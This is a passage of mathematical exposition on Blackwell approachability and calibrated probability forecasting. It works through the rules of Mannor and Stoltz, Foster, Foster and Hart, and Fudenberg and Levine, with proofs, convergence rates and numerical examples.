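In each round the allowance falls by exactly the amount by which the expected squared distance can rise, so Zₙ is a supermartingale. The sum in brackets is at most 1/n, so the expected value of Zₙ is at most 2κ/n. By an inequality of Joseph Doob's, the probability that a non-negative supermartingale ever reaches a given level from round n onwards is at most its expected value in round n divided by that level. For the level η², this means

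probability that the distance is η or more in any round from n onwards ≤ 2κ/(η² n)

For every η, the right-hand side tends to zero as n grows, so the distance converges to zero with probability one. The bound does not depend on the opponent's strategy, so the same N works against every strategy, as Perchet's definition requires. In the guessing game, the distance stays below 0.05 from round 85,000 onwards with probability at least 99 percent.

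A sharper bound holds at any single round. Mannor and Stoltz (2010), in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration*, cite a bound on the distance after T rounds, which is at most a constant times √(ln(1/ρ)/T) with probability at least 1 − ρ. Cutting the chance of failure from 1 percent to 1 in 10,000 therefore only doubles the number of rounds needed to guarantee the same distance. One way to get such a rate is a variant, described by Perchet, in which the player averages its expected payoffs g(xₙ, bₙ) instead of the payoffs it drew. The recursion then holds without taking expectations. The two averages differ only because of the player's random draws, and the difference is an average of bounded terms with mean zero, which is very unlikely to be large.

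### Targets out of reach

The response condition is also necessary. If it fails at some mixed action y₀, the opponent can play y₀ in every round. By the law of large numbers, the average payoff gets close to g(x̄, y₀), where x̄ gives the frequency of each of the player's actions. This point lies in the set U from the equivalence proof. Since U is closed, bounded and disjoint from S, all its points are at least some fixed distance γ > 0 from S. The average payoff therefore ends up about γ or more away from S however the player behaves. Every closed convex set is either approachable or excludable.

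Suppose the guesser tries to keep both shares of misses at or below 0.2. If the hider tosses a fair coin, the shares add up to about 1/2, but in the new target they add up to at most 0.4. The distance from the target therefore cannot settle below 0.1/√2, or about 0.07.

Perchet shows that even when a convex set is unapproachable, the same projection strategy still brings the average as close to it as the worst opposing mixed action allows. Here the distance falls to about 0.07 or less, and the guesser does not need to know that number in advance. This is useful because checking the response condition can be hard. Perchet cites a proof by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that deciding whether a convex set is approachable is NP-hard, even when the set is just the origin, so no efficient method for all cases is known or expected.

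### Targets that are not convex

The distance recursion requires only a closest point and a mixed action that keeps the expected payoff on the correct side of the boundary through that point, so the set need not be convex. Perchet calls a closed set a B-set, after Blackwell, if such a point and action exist for every possible average payoff. Every B-set is approachable, and Perchet reports Spinat's theorem that a closed set is approachable if and only if it contains a B-set.

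The response condition does not guarantee approachability when the target is not convex. Suppose a player and an opponent each write down −1 or +1 in every round, the payoff is the sum of the two numbers, and the target is the set of two points −1 and +1. If the opponent's number has a known mean μ ≥ 0, the player can choose a number with mean 1 − μ and get an expected payoff of +1. If μ < 0, the player can choose a number with mean −1 − μ and get an expected payoff of −1. The response condition therefore holds. But an opponent who writes −1 whenever the running total is positive, and +1 otherwise, keeps the total at 0 or 2, so the average payoff tends to zero, midway between the two target points.

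Some non-convex sets are neither approachable nor excludable, and *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory* (2011) credits the first example to Blackwell. In one example, the player chooses between "stop", which gives (0, 0), and "go", which gives (1, 0) or (1, 1) depending on the opponent's choice. The target set consists of two vertical segments, one where the first entry is 1/2 and the second is between 0 and 1/4, and one where the first entry is 1 and the second is between 1/4 and 1.

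A player who knows that the game lasts an even number T of rounds can hit this target exactly. The player plays "go" for the first half of the game. If the opponent chose (1, 1) in at most half of those rounds, the player stops for the rest of the game and finishes on the left segment. Otherwise the player keeps going and finishes on the right segment. The opponent therefore cannot exclude the target.

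But the player cannot keep the average near the target forever. Late in the game, each round moves the average only slightly, so it cannot jump across the gap between the segments and must stay near one of them. If it stays near the left segment, the player must keep playing "go" about half the time, and the opponent can answer with (1, 1) until the second entry approaches 1/2. If it stays near the right segment, the opponent can answer with (1, 0) until the second entry approaches 0.

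A set is weakly approachable if, for every sufficiently long game of known length, the player has a strategy that brings the average payoff close to the set by the end. Blackwell conjectured that every set is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable, and Vieille proved this in *Weak Approachability*, using results about games played in continuous time. Knowing the game's length in advance can determine whether the player succeeds only when the set is non-convex.

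### One small game per round

Hart's proof applies the minimax theorem once, to the whole game, whereas Blackwell's strategy applies it in every round, to a game with one row for each action of the player and one column for each action of the opponent. With ten grid values and two possible outcomes, the forecaster's table has only 20 entries. Mannor and Stoltz solve each round's game by linear programming, but a formula is sometimes enough, as in the guessing game.

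The player does not have to store the history either, because its next mixed action depends only on the current average payoff, which it can update from the latest payoff and the number of rounds played. Perchet points out that the player does not need to see the opponent's actions, as long as it sees its own payoffs.

The strategy does not depend on the horizon T. The player uses the same rule in every round, and the bound √(κ/n) holds for every n, so the player does not need the block restarts that Hart's strategy requires.

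The strategy can still take a lot of computation. *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) notes that the obstacle is often finding the closest point of a complicated target set, and that the strategy does not always converge at the best possible rate. A player who can choose how to write the payoffs and the target therefore has good reason to pick a target whose closest point is easy to find.

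## Calibration written as an approachability game

Applying Blackwell's approachability theorem to calibration requires a vector payoff and a target set. Mannor and Stoltz choose them so that checking the theorem's response condition takes one line. Their construction also covers forecasts with any finite number of outcomes, such as rain, snow and dry weather.

### The payoff and the target set

With A possible outcomes, a forecast is a list of A probabilities that add up to 1. The outcome is also a list, with a 1 for what happened and 0 everywhere else. The residual is still the outcome minus the forecast, entry by entry. If the forecast is 20 percent rain, 30 percent snow and 50 percent dry, and it snows, the residual vector is (−0.2, 0.7, −0.5).

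The forecaster chooses from a grid of N such lists, p₁ to p_N, fine enough that every probability distribution over the outcomes is within ε of some list in the grid. The size of a list is the sum of the absolute values of its entries, and the distance between two lists is the size of their difference. Mannor and Stoltz allow other ways of measuring distance, but this one leads to the simplest calculations.

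The payoff vector has N blocks, one for each grid forecast, and each block has A entries. When the forecaster announces pₖ, block k holds that day's residual vector and the other blocks are zero. With ten grid forecasts and three outcomes, the payoff has 30 entries, at most three of which are nonzero.

After T rounds, block k of the average payoff is the sum of the residual vectors from the days with forecast pₖ, divided by T. Adding up the sizes of the blocks gives the calibration score. The target set C therefore consists of all vectors whose block sizes add up to at most ε:

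size of block 1 + size of block 2 + ... + size of block N ≤ ε

This set is closed and convex, and a forecaster who can force the average payoff to converge to it is epsilon-calibrated.

For a yes/no event, a block has one entry for rain and one for no rain, and the two are always equal and opposite. Dropping one leaves a single number per forecast and halves every size, so the score matches its earlier definition. Abernethy and colleagues, who found a similar proof at about the same time, use this shorter form.

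### The one-line check

If the forecaster knows that today's outcome has distribution q, it can announce the grid forecast pₖ nearest to q. The expected payoff is then q − pₖ in block k and zero elsewhere. This payoff lies in C because the size of q − pₖ is at most ε.

This is the response condition, so C is approachable and an epsilon-calibrated forecaster exists. The reply is the same as in Hart's proof, but the calculation doesn't involve T days of random noise, because the response condition concerns expected payoffs in a single round and the proof of Blackwell's theorem already accounts for the noise. In a 1999 proof, Foster instead checks the half-space condition by constructing a suitable lottery over forecasts for each half-space. Abernethy and colleagues find this approach harder and less intuitive.

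### One round with two forecasts

Let the event be rain and let the grid contain only 1/4 and 3/4. Every probability is within 1/4 of one of them, so ε can be 1/4. The average payoff is a point (x₁, x₂), with one coordinate for each forecast, and the target is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1/4.

Suppose that over 40 days the forecaster has announced 25 percent and 75 percent 20 times each. It rained on 17 of the 20 days with a 25 percent forecast and on 7 of the 20 days with a 75 percent forecast. The forecasts implied 5 and 15 rainy days, so the residuals add up to +12 and −8. Dividing by 40 gives an average payoff of (0.3, −0.2), and the score is 0.5.

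The closest point of the diamond is (0.175, −0.075), which comes from shrinking both coordinates by 0.125. The line from this point to the average runs in the direction (1, −1), so Blackwell's strategy requires the expected payoff to satisfy

x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.25

whatever the outcome. Let w be the probability of announcing 25 percent.

- If it rains, the expected payoff is (0.75w, 0.25(1 − w)), and x₁ − x₂ = w − 0.25. The condition requires w to be at most 1/2.
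- If it stays dry, the expected payoff is (−0.25w, −0.75(1 − w)), and x₁ − x₂ = 0.75 − w. The condition requires w to be at least 1/2.

The only valid choice is to announce each forecast with probability 1/2. The expected payoff is then (0.375, 0.125) if it rains and (−0.125, −0.375) if it does not. Both points are outside the diamond, but they lie on the boundary of the half-space, which is sufficient for Blackwell's strategy.

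The calibration error is now 20. On a wet day it rises by 0.75 if the forecast was 25 percent and falls by 0.25 if the forecast was 75 percent. On a dry day these two changes are swapped. If the two forecasts are equally likely, the expected rise is 0.25 whether the day is wet or dry. That is half the average daily rise over the first 40 days, so the expected score falls from 0.5 to 20.25/41, or about 0.494. With unequal probabilities, the adversary could pick the outcome with the larger expected rise.

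With other records, the forecaster has more freedom. Suppose it had announced 25 percent on 24 days, 22 of them wet, and 75 percent on 16 days, 10 of them wet. The average payoff would be (0.4, −0.05), and the closest point would be (0.25, 0), a corner of the diamond. The condition becomes 3x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.75, and any w from 0 to 0.4 satisfies it. The forecaster now has to choose the 75 percent forecast more often than the 25 percent one, because most of the error comes from days when it announced 25 percent.

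### Computing the forecast

In each round, the forecaster has to find the closest point of C and then a lottery over the grid that keeps the expected payoff in the half-space.

The forecaster finds the closest point by soft thresholding. It shrinks every entry of the average payoff towards zero by the same amount μ, sets entries of size less than μ to zero, and chooses μ so that the remaining sizes add up to ε. In the two examples above, μ is 0.125 and 0.15. The entries shrink equally because, on each flat face of C, their signs are fixed and their sizes have a fixed sum, so a vector perpendicular to the face has entries of equal size. Mannor and Stoltz find μ by binary search, in time proportional to the number of entries, A × N, for a given precision.

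The difference between the average payoff and its closest point gives a weight for each entry. For each grid forecast and each outcome, the forecaster computes the weighted sum of the payoff's entries. This gives a table with N rows and A columns. In the 40-day example, with the weights scaled to +1 and −1, the table is:

| Forecast | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 percent | +0.75 | −0.25 |
| 75 percent | −0.25 | +0.75 |
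| Half each | +0.25 | +0.25 |

The forecaster needs a probability distribution over the rows that minimizes the largest expected entry. Finding it is a linear program, which standard methods solve in time polynomial in N and A. Blackwell's theorem guarantees that the solution meets the half-space condition.

An approximate solution is also enough, and the multiplicative weights algorithm can find one. It starts with equal weights on the N forecasts. At each step it finds the outcome with the highest expected entry under the current lottery, then reduces the forecasts' weights, with larger reductions for forecasts that have higher entries for that outcome. After on the order of (ln N)/δ² steps, the average of the lotteries is within δ of the best possible. If the largest weight in the table has size 1, the forecaster can absorb this inaccuracy by aiming for a slightly larger target, in which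 the block sizes add up to at most ε + δ. Setting δ equal to ε guarantees a long-run score of at most 2ε, and Mannor and Stoltz estimate that the computation per round is on the order of A × N × (ln N)/ε².

For yes/no events, a formula gives the probability of announcing each forecast. Abernethy and colleagues look for two neighbouring grid forecasts where the lower one has a positive weight and the higher one has a negative or zero weight, and announce each with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its weight. If the lowest grid forecast's weight is not positive, or the highest's is not negative, they announce that forecast for certain. In the 40-day example the weights are equal in size, so each forecast gets probability 1/2. In the other example the weight on 25 percent is three times the size of its neighbour's, so 25 percent gets probability 1/4. Binary search finds the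 pair in about log₂ N steps.

### Why the forecaster has to draw

Mannor and Stoltz point out that a forecaster cannot achieve calibration by announcing the mean of the lottery, 50 percent in the 40-day example, instead of drawing 25 or 75 percent at random. The lottery depends only on the history, so a forecaster who announces its mean is deterministic, and Oakes's rule prevents it from being calibrated. Announcing the grid forecast closest to the mean fails for the same reason.

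The vector payoff shows why announcing 50 percent is worse than using the lottery. With 50 percent added to the grid as a third forecast, the average payoff after 40 days is (0.3, 0, −0.2). On a wet day, the lottery adds an expected 0.375 to the total for 25 percent and 0.125 to the total for 75 percent, where it offsets part of the shortage of rain. The total calibration error therefore rises by an expected 0.25. Announcing 50 percent instead adds 0.5 to the middle coordinate, which has no shortage to offset, so the error rises by the full 0.5.

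On a fine grid, the two forecasts in a lottery can be very close. For yes/no events, the formula may randomize between 30 and 31 percent, a difference few users would notice.

### The rate for A outcomes

Blackwell's strategy keeps the expected Euclidean distance between the average payoff and C at or below √(κ/T). Each payoff has only one nonzero block, so its Euclidean length is at most √2 and, when ε ≤ 1, κ < 6 for any N and A.

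The calibration score adds up absolute values, however, and the average payoff can have up to A × N nonzero entries. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of their absolute values is at most √(AN) times the Euclidean length. The score is at most the size of the closest point plus the size of the remaining difference, which gives

expected calibration score ≤ ε + √(κAN/T)

In the single-number form with forecasts 1/4 and 3/4, there are two entries and κ is 1, so the bound is 0.25 + √(2/T), or about 0.295 after 1,000 rounds.

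A forecast for A outcomes has A − 1 probabilities that can vary freely, because the last one is determined by the rest. The number of grid forecasts N therefore grows like ε^(−(A−1)). Ignoring constants that depend on A, the bound becomes

ε + 1/√(ε^(A−1) × T)

The two terms are equal when ε^(A+1) = 1/T, so the best choice is ε = T^(−1/(A+1)), which gives a score of the same order. For two outcomes this is T^(−1/3), as in Hart's proof. Mannor and Stoltz believed theirs was the first rate for more than two outcomes.

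| Outcomes | Forecasts in steps of 10 percent | Order of the score | Factor by which T must grow to cut the bound tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | T^(−1/3) | 1,000 |
| 3 | 66 | T^(−1/4) | 10,000 |
| 5 | 1,001 | T^(−1/6) | 1 million |
| 10 | 92,378 | T^(−1/11) | 100 billion |

The grid has to grow faster than the second column shows. With two outcomes, steps of 10 percent put every distribution within 0.1 of the grid, but with ten outcomes some distributions are 0.5 away. Keeping ε fixed as the number of outcomes grows therefore also requires smaller steps.

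The running time per round grows in the same way. Substituting the grid size into the running time of multiplicative weights gives about ε^(−(A+1)), which is polynomial in 1/ε when the number of outcomes A is fixed, but exponential in A. Mannor and Stoltz estimate that an older method based on minimising regret would take about ε^(−2(A−1)) per round if extended to many outcomes, which is slower when A is more than 3.

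Some of this running time is probably unavoidable. *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* (Hazan and Kakade, 2012) shows that, for a form of continuous calibration, an algorithm whose total running time is polynomial in both A and 1/ε would yield an efficient randomised method for finding approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games. Computer scientists widely believe that no such method exists. The result does not rule out algorithms that are polynomial in A when ε is fixed. *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time* (Peng, 2025) and *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights* (Fishelson and Mohri, 2026) achieve calibration in a number of rounds polynomial in A for fixed ε by taking forecasts from averages of past outcomes instead of a fixed grid.

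### Restarting with finer grids

Mannor and Stoltz remove the error ε left by a fixed grid by dividing time into blocks of rounds and restarting in each block with a finer grid. Block r lasts 2^r rounds and uses ε = 2^(−r/(A+1)), which balances the two terms of the bound for that length.

With two outcomes, ε halves each time the block length grows eightfold. A block of 64 rounds has ε = 1/4 and can use the forecasts 1/4 and 3/4. A block of 512 rounds has ε = 1/8 and can use 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. A block of 4,096 rounds can use eight forecasts. The blocks must grow faster than the grid so that the number of rounds per grid forecast keeps increasing.

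As with the restarts of Hart's strategy, the total calibration error is at most the sum of the errors in the separate blocks. For two outcomes, the bound on the error in block r is a constant times 2^(2r/3). These bounds grow geometrically, so the last few blocks account for most of their sum. At the end of a block, the sum of the bounds is about 1.7 times the bound for a forecaster who knew T in advance and used a single grid throughout. The score is therefore still of order T^(−1/3) and tends to zero.

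Restarting Hart's strategy gave a rate of only T^(−1/4). Its blocks had to be short compared with the time already elapsed, because a bad stretch in the middle of a long block could have made the calibration score large. Blackwell's bound holds after every round, so the blocks can double in length without this risk.

Because the grid changes from block to block, a forecast value may appear in only one block. Mannor and Stoltz therefore state the final guarantee for groups of forecasts, such as all rain forecasts between 60 and 70 percent. The sum of the residual vectors in each group, divided by T, tends to zero at the same rate for all groups.

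This convergence holds with probability one. For each T, Mannor and Stoltz use a bound that fails with probability at most 1/T². These probabilities have a finite sum, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the bound almost surely fails for only finitely many T. Making the failures this rare adds a factor of √(ln T) to the rate. Perchet uses a regret-based strategy to remove this factor for any single group of forecasts fixed in advance. The expected length of the group's average residual vector is then at most 7 × T^(−1/(A+1)), and the constant 7 does not depend on the number of outcomes.

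## Choosing each forecast to offset past errors

Mannor and Stoltz's forecaster has to find a closest point and solve a linear program every day. For yes/no events, a forecaster can use simple arithmetic instead. It keeps a record of the error at each forecast value and chooses forecasts so that today's error tends to cancel past ones. The proof mostly consists of expanding a square.

### The cross term

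Let S be the sum of the squared running totals G(p)² over all forecast values. If today's forecast is c and the outcome is y, then G(c) becomes G(c) + (y − c) and the other totals stay the same. S therefore changes by

2 G(c)(y − c) + (y − c)²

Each squared residual is at most 1, so together they add at most T to S over T rounds. The cross term, 2 G(c)(y − c), can be much larger because G(c) can grow in proportion to T. For example, if a forecaster says 50 percent every day and it always rains, S reaches T²/4 after T days, nearly all of it from cross terms.

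If the cross term were never positive, S would be at most T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the calibration error on a grid of k values would then be at most √(kT), and the score at most √(k/T), which tends to zero as T grows. The forecaster therefore tries to meet the hedging condition, which requires the expected value of G(c)(y − c) over its random draw to be at most zero, or nearly so, whether or not it rains. This is Blackwell's half-space condition with the origin as the target.

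*In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) applies the same idea to a simpler problem, where the goal is only to keep the sum of all residuals small. The forecaster predicts 1 when the sum of past residuals is positive and 0 otherwise. A forecast of 1 cannot produce a positive residual and a forecast of 0 cannot produce a negative one, so the cross term is never positive. This forecaster ends up predicting the previous day's outcome, and the sum never exceeds 1.

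This method can still produce badly calibrated forecasts. If wet and dry days alternate, starting with a wet one, it forecasts 0 before every wet day and 1 before every dry day, which gives a calibration score of 1. Calibration requires a separate total for each forecast value, so changing the forecast changes both today's residual and the total that multiplies it. When every total is nonzero, there may be no single forecast that keeps the cross term small for both outcomes, and the forecaster then has to randomise.

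### Foster's rule

Foster begins with the way psychologists measure calibration. They sort a person's forecasts into intervals and check whether the events in each interval happened about as often as its midpoint suggests. Foster divides the range from 0 to 1 into N equal bins, with bin i running from (i − 1)/N to i/N, and lets the forecaster announce only the midpoints. A bin is in order if the frequency of rain on its days lies anywhere inside it. Two numbers measure how far a bin is out of order:

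deficit dᵢ = share of all days in bin i × ((i − 1)/N − frequency of rain on those days)

excess eᵢ = share of all days in bin i × (frequency of rain on those days − i/N)

A positive deficit means it rained too rarely on the bin's days, and a positive excess means it rained too often, so a bin cannot have both. The calibration score equals 1/(2N) plus the sum over all bins of the larger of dᵢ and eᵢ. So if the forecaster drives every positive deficit and excess to zero, the score's long-run limit is at most 1/(2N).

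The rule has two cases:

1. If some bin is in order or unused, announce its midpoint.
2. Otherwise, find neighbouring bins i − 1 and i such that bin i − 1 has an excess and bin i has a deficit. Announce the midpoint of bin i − 1 with probability dᵢ/(dᵢ + eᵢ₋₁) and the midpoint of bin i with probability eᵢ₋₁/(dᵢ + eᵢ₋₁).

Such a pair always exists in case 2. The lowest bin cannot have a deficit, because a frequency cannot be below 0, so it must have an excess. Likewise, the highest bin must have a deficit. The first bin with a deficit, counting up from the lowest, comes directly after one with an excess.

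Foster's paper gives the two forecasts as the midpoints of bins i and i + 1, although its proof uses bins i − 1 and i. The printed rule cannot be right, because with only two bins it would sometimes require a forecast from a third. Carvajal (2009), in *Statistical calibration*, treats this as a typographical error and gives the corrected rule. Carvajal's formula was also published with a typo, which a later copy of the article corrects.

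To check Blackwell's condition, we give the vector payoff two entries for each bin, a deficit and an excess. On a day with a forecast from bin i, that bin's deficit entry is (i − 1)/N − y, its excess entry is y − i/N, and all other entries are 0. The entries of the average payoff are then the deficits and excesses. The target set is the negative orthant, the set of vectors with no positive entries.

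The point in the target closest to the average is the average with each positive entry replaced by 0. Subtracting this point from the average leaves the positive deficits and excesses, which are the weights in Blackwell's condition. The condition requires the weighted sum of the expected payoff's entries to be at most zero for both outcomes.

If the forecaster announces the midpoint of a bin that is in order, the weights on that bin's entries are 0, and so is the weighted payoff. In case 2, the entry that counts for bin i − 1 is its excess entry, y − (i − 1)/N, and the one that counts for bin i is its deficit entry, (i − 1)/N − y. These are equal and opposite because the bins share an edge. Write e for the excess of bin i − 1 and d for the deficit of bin i. The expected weighted payoff is

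(y − (i − 1)/N) × (probability of bin i − 1 × e − probability of bin i × d)

Both products in the second bracket equal de/(d + e), so the expression is exactly zero whether or not it rains.

In the earlier 40-day record, it rained on 17 of the 20 days forecast at 25 percent and on 7 of the 20 days forecast at 75 percent. The lower bin, from 0 to 0.5, has an excess of 0.5 × (0.85 − 0.5) = 0.175. The upper bin has a deficit of 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.35) = 0.075. The forecaster therefore forecasts 25 percent with probability 0.3 and 75 percent with probability 0.7. Mannor and Stoltz's strategy gave each forecast probability 1/2, because its target set weights the two errors equally, while Foster's weights them by size.

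The speed of convergence follows from the same expansion as before. Multiply each positive deficit or excess by the number of days so far. The sum of the squares of these totals rises by at most 1 a day in expectation, because the cross term is zero and one day changes a total by at most 1. After T days the expected sum of squares is at most T, and at most N of the totals are positive, so

expected calibration score ≤ 1/(2N) + √(N/T)

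With ten bins, this is 0.15 after 1,000 days. Setting N near the cube root of T gives a score of order T^(−1/3). This is the same order as in Hart's proof, but the rule here takes a few operations per bin.

Foster writes that the algorithm is almost identical to the first one found with Vohra in 1991. The proof for that algorithm was very long, and Foster thanks Hart for the short one. Foster also notes that the randomisation hides only the last digit of the forecast, because the two possible forecasts are always neighbours.

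### A simpler rule

Foster and Hart do without the bins, deficits and excesses. Their grid is 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1, and for each grid value p the forecaster records the average error e(p) = G(p)/n(p), the frequency of rain on the days with forecast p minus p itself. Unused forecasts have an average error of 0. The rule is:

1. If some grid value has an average error of 0, announce it.
2. Otherwise, find neighbouring grid values where the lower one has a positive average error and the higher one has a negative average error. Announce each with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its average error.

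If no grid value has an error of 0, then e(0) must be positive and e(1) negative, so the sign changes from positive to negative somewhere on the grid. Unused grid values count as having no error, so the forecaster tries every value before randomising.

Suppose the grid is 0, 0.2, 0.4, ..., 1 and every forecast on it has a nonzero average error. Forecast 0.4 has an average error of +0.2, so it has rained on 60 percent of the days with that forecast. Forecast 0.6 has an average error of −0.1, so it has rained on 50 percent of its days. The forecaster announces 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.6 with probability 2/3. The table shows the average error multiplied by today's residual.

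| Forecast | Probability | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.2 × 0.6 = +0.12 | 0.2 × (−0.4) = −0.08 |
| 0.6 | 2/3 | −0.1 × 0.4 = −0.04 | −0.1 × (−0.6) = +0.06 |
| Expected value | | +0.0133 | +0.0133 |

The adversary gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. To see why, let c₁ and c₂ be the lower and higher forecasts, with errors e₁ and e₂ and probabilities p₁ and p₂. The expected product is

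(p₁e₁ + p₂e₂)(y − c₂) + p₁e₁(c₂ − c₁)

The probabilities make the first bracket zero, which removes the outcome y from the expression and leaves p₁e₁ times the grid spacing, here 0.0667 × 0.2. This is slightly above zero, so the rule meets the hedging condition only approximately, but a finer grid makes the remainder smaller. If the error were negative at 0.4 and positive at 0.6, the expected product would be negative and the condition would be fully met, but a pair with these signs does not always exist.

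### The bound 1/(2N)

The proof follows the sum Q of n(p) e(p)² over all grid values. Q/T is the squared version of the calibration score, and the square of the ordinary score is never larger. Suppose the forecaster has used today's forecast n times before with average error e, and today's residual is r. Then Q changes by

2er − e² + (r − e)²/(n + 1)

The rule makes p₁e₁ equal to p₂|e₂|, so each is half the expected value of |e|. The expected value of 2er is therefore the expected value of |e|/N. Subtracting e² leaves |e|/N − e², which has a maximum of 1/(4N²) at |e| = 1/(2N). If a forecast has zero error, announcing it makes both terms zero.

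In the last term, r − e is today's outcome minus the past frequency of rain at that forecast, so its square is at most 1. The term is then at most 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on as the forecaster reuses a grid value, and these add up to at most 1 + ln T. There are N + 1 grid values, so

expected value of Q/T ≤ 1/(4N²) + (N + 1)(1 + ln T)/T

As T grows, the right-hand side tends to 1/(4N²), so the limit of the expected calibration score is at most the square root of this, 1/(2N). With N = 10, the bound on the expected score is about 0.062 after 100,000 days and 0.052 after a million, and its limit is 0.05. Foster and Hart show that, with probability one, the score itself is also at most 1/(2N) in the limit.

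In the example, suppose the forecaster has forecast 0.4 on 100 days and 0.6 on another 100. Those days have contributed 100 × 0.2² + 100 × 0.1² = 5 to Q, or 0.025 per day. The next day adds an expected 0.009 if it rains and 0.010 if it does not. Both are below 0.025, so the expected average falls either way.

No forecaster on this grid can guarantee an error below 1/(2N). The adversary can make it rain independently each day with a probability halfway between two adjacent grid values, as in the earlier example with probability 0.35. Every permitted forecast is then at least 1/(2N) from the long-run frequency.

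Foster's rule reaches the same limit with N midpoints, so Foster and Hart's rule is simpler but not more accurate. The bound for Foster and Hart's rule also converges slightly more slowly, since the best choice of N gives a score of order (ln T/T)^(1/3), compared with T^(−1/3) for Foster's rule.

Using the totals G(p) in place of the average errors would weaken the guarantee. Zhang shows that if the expected product of G(c) and today's residual is at most η√S, the typical size of √S is at most √T + 2ηT. Since η is at most the grid spacing 1/N, √S/T settles at or below about 2/N. But the calibration score adds up N + 1 absolute values, and this sum can be √(N + 1) times as large as √S/T. The bound on the score is then of order 1/√N, which on a grid of whole percentages is far above the 0.005 guaranteed when using average errors. Zhang avoids this loss by applying the hedging step, as one layer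 of a faster algorithm, to internal estimates of the chance of rain on a grid with spacing 1/√T.

Randomising between two neighbouring forecasts also works for other measures of calibration. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025), the forecaster does this to control the step calibration error, which groups all forecasts up to a threshold. The expected error is of order √(T log T), even against an adaptive adversary.

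### More than two outcomes

When the outcomes are rain, snow and dry weather, the average error at each forecast is a vector and the forecasts in the grid no longer line up from lowest to highest, so looking for a change of sign is not enough. Foster and Hart instead use the minimax theorem to prove a lemma about lotteries over forecasts.

Let C be the set of all possible forecasts, a closed, bounded and convex set in m dimensions. Take a finite grid such that every point of C is less than δ from a grid point in ordinary Euclidean distance, and attach any vector f(c) to each grid forecast c. The lemma says that there is a lottery over the grid for which

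expected value of f(c)·(y − c) ≤ δ × expected length of f(c)

for every y in C. If f(c) is the average error at c, this is the hedging condition with a small allowance.

The proof uses a one-day game in which the forecaster picks c, the adversary picks an outcome y, and the forecaster's loss is f(c)·(y − c) − δ‖f(c)‖. If the forecaster knows the adversary's mixed action, it can compute the mean outcome, which lies in C because C is convex, and announce a grid forecast within δ of that mean. The expected value of f(c)·(y − c) depends only on the mean outcome and is at most δ‖f(c)‖, so the expected loss is at most zero. By the minimax theorem, a single lottery over grid forecasts keeps the expected loss at or below zero against every outcome.

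This reply uses the same rounding as Hart's proof, but the game lasts only one day, so the forecaster can find the lottery by linear programming. If infinitely many outcomes are possible, Foster and Hart let the adversary choose from a second, finer grid and include the extra rounding error in δ.

The lottery never needs more than m + 3 forecasts. The inequality depends on the lottery only through the averages of m + 2 numbers: the m entries of f(c), the product f(c)·c and the length of f(c). By Carathéodory's theorem, an average of points in m + 2 dimensions is also an average of at most m + 3 of them. With rain, snow and dry weather, m is 2, so the forecaster needs at most five forecasts in the lottery, even when choosing from the grid of 66 forecasts in steps of 10 percent.

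These forecasts may be far apart. Foster and Hart also prove a version with at most m + 1 forecasts, all close together, but it relies on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

Almost the same calibration proof works here. The expected change in Q now includes a term of at most 2δ|e| − |e|², where |e| is the length of the error vector, and this term never exceeds δ². The long-run score is therefore at most δ. The number of grid forecasts affects only the term that vanishes as T grows.

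Using average errors instead of totals matters more here than it does for yes/no events. With totals, the bound would be about δ√k for a grid of k forecasts. In two dimensions k grows like 1/δ², so refining the grid would not reduce the bound, and in higher dimensions refining would make it worse.

The allowance in the lemma cannot be smaller than the greatest distance from a point of C to the grid. Let x be a point of C at that distance from the grid, and for each grid point c, let f(c) be the unit vector from c towards x. If y = x, then f(c)·(y − c) is the distance from c to x, and no grid point is closer to x than the greatest distance. The average of f(c)·(y − c) over any random choice of forecast is therefore at least that distance too.

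### Fudenberg and Levine's rule

In *An Easier Way to Calibrate*, a note first written in 1995, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) had already applied the minimax theorem round by round. Their forecaster starts by making every grid forecast K times, regardless of the weather. After that, it plays a new zero-sum game each day. The rows are the forecasts, the columns are the outcomes, and each entry is the amount by which that pair would change Q. The forecaster draws its forecast from the probability distribution that minimises the largest expected change.

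To bound this change, Fudenberg and Levine suppose that the forecaster knows the probabilities of today's outcomes and announces the nearest grid forecast. Let λ be the greatest distance from any possible forecast to the grid. Rounding then adds at most λ² to the expected change in Q, and the randomness of the outcome adds at most 1/(K + 1), because the forecaster has already used every forecast at least K times. By the minimax theorem, some lottery achieves the same bound without knowledge of the probabilities:

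expected change in Q ≤ λ² + 1/(K + 1)

For yes/no events with forecasts on the grid 0, 0.1, ..., 1, λ is 0.05. With K = 99, the initial phase takes 1,089 days and the bound is 0.0125, so the calibration score settles at or below the square root of that bound, about 0.112. The forecaster has to lengthen the initial phase to bring the guarantee closer to 0.05.

Foster and Hart avoid this phase by leaving the (r − e)²/(n + 1) term out of the day's game. They choose the lottery to control only the cross term and show separately that the remaining terms add up to no more than a multiple of ln T.

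Fudenberg and Levine note that their proof does not show what the minimax lottery is. This matters much less than in Hart's proof, because each day's game is small enough to solve by linear programming. Foster and Hart's binary rule replaces the linear program with a formula.

### Correcting the record

Foster and Hart consider "forecasting" a misnomer for these rules and suggest "backcasting", because the forecaster chooses each forecast to offset its past errors. In slides on the paper, Hart calls this idea the "Politicians' Lemma". Carvajal similarly writes that the algorithm uses the history only to compensate for its own past inaccuracies, not to learn about the future.

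In the example with forecasts 0.4 and 0.6, it has rained on 60 percent of the days with the lower forecast and 50 percent of the days with the higher one. Someone who treated this record as evidence about tomorrow would put the chance of rain between 50 and 60 percent. The rule still forecasts 40 percent one time in three, because a dry day would then offset some of the excess rain on 40 percent days. The forecaster would randomize in the same way whether the sky was clear or stormy, and even if all the rain on the 40 percent days had fallen in the past month.

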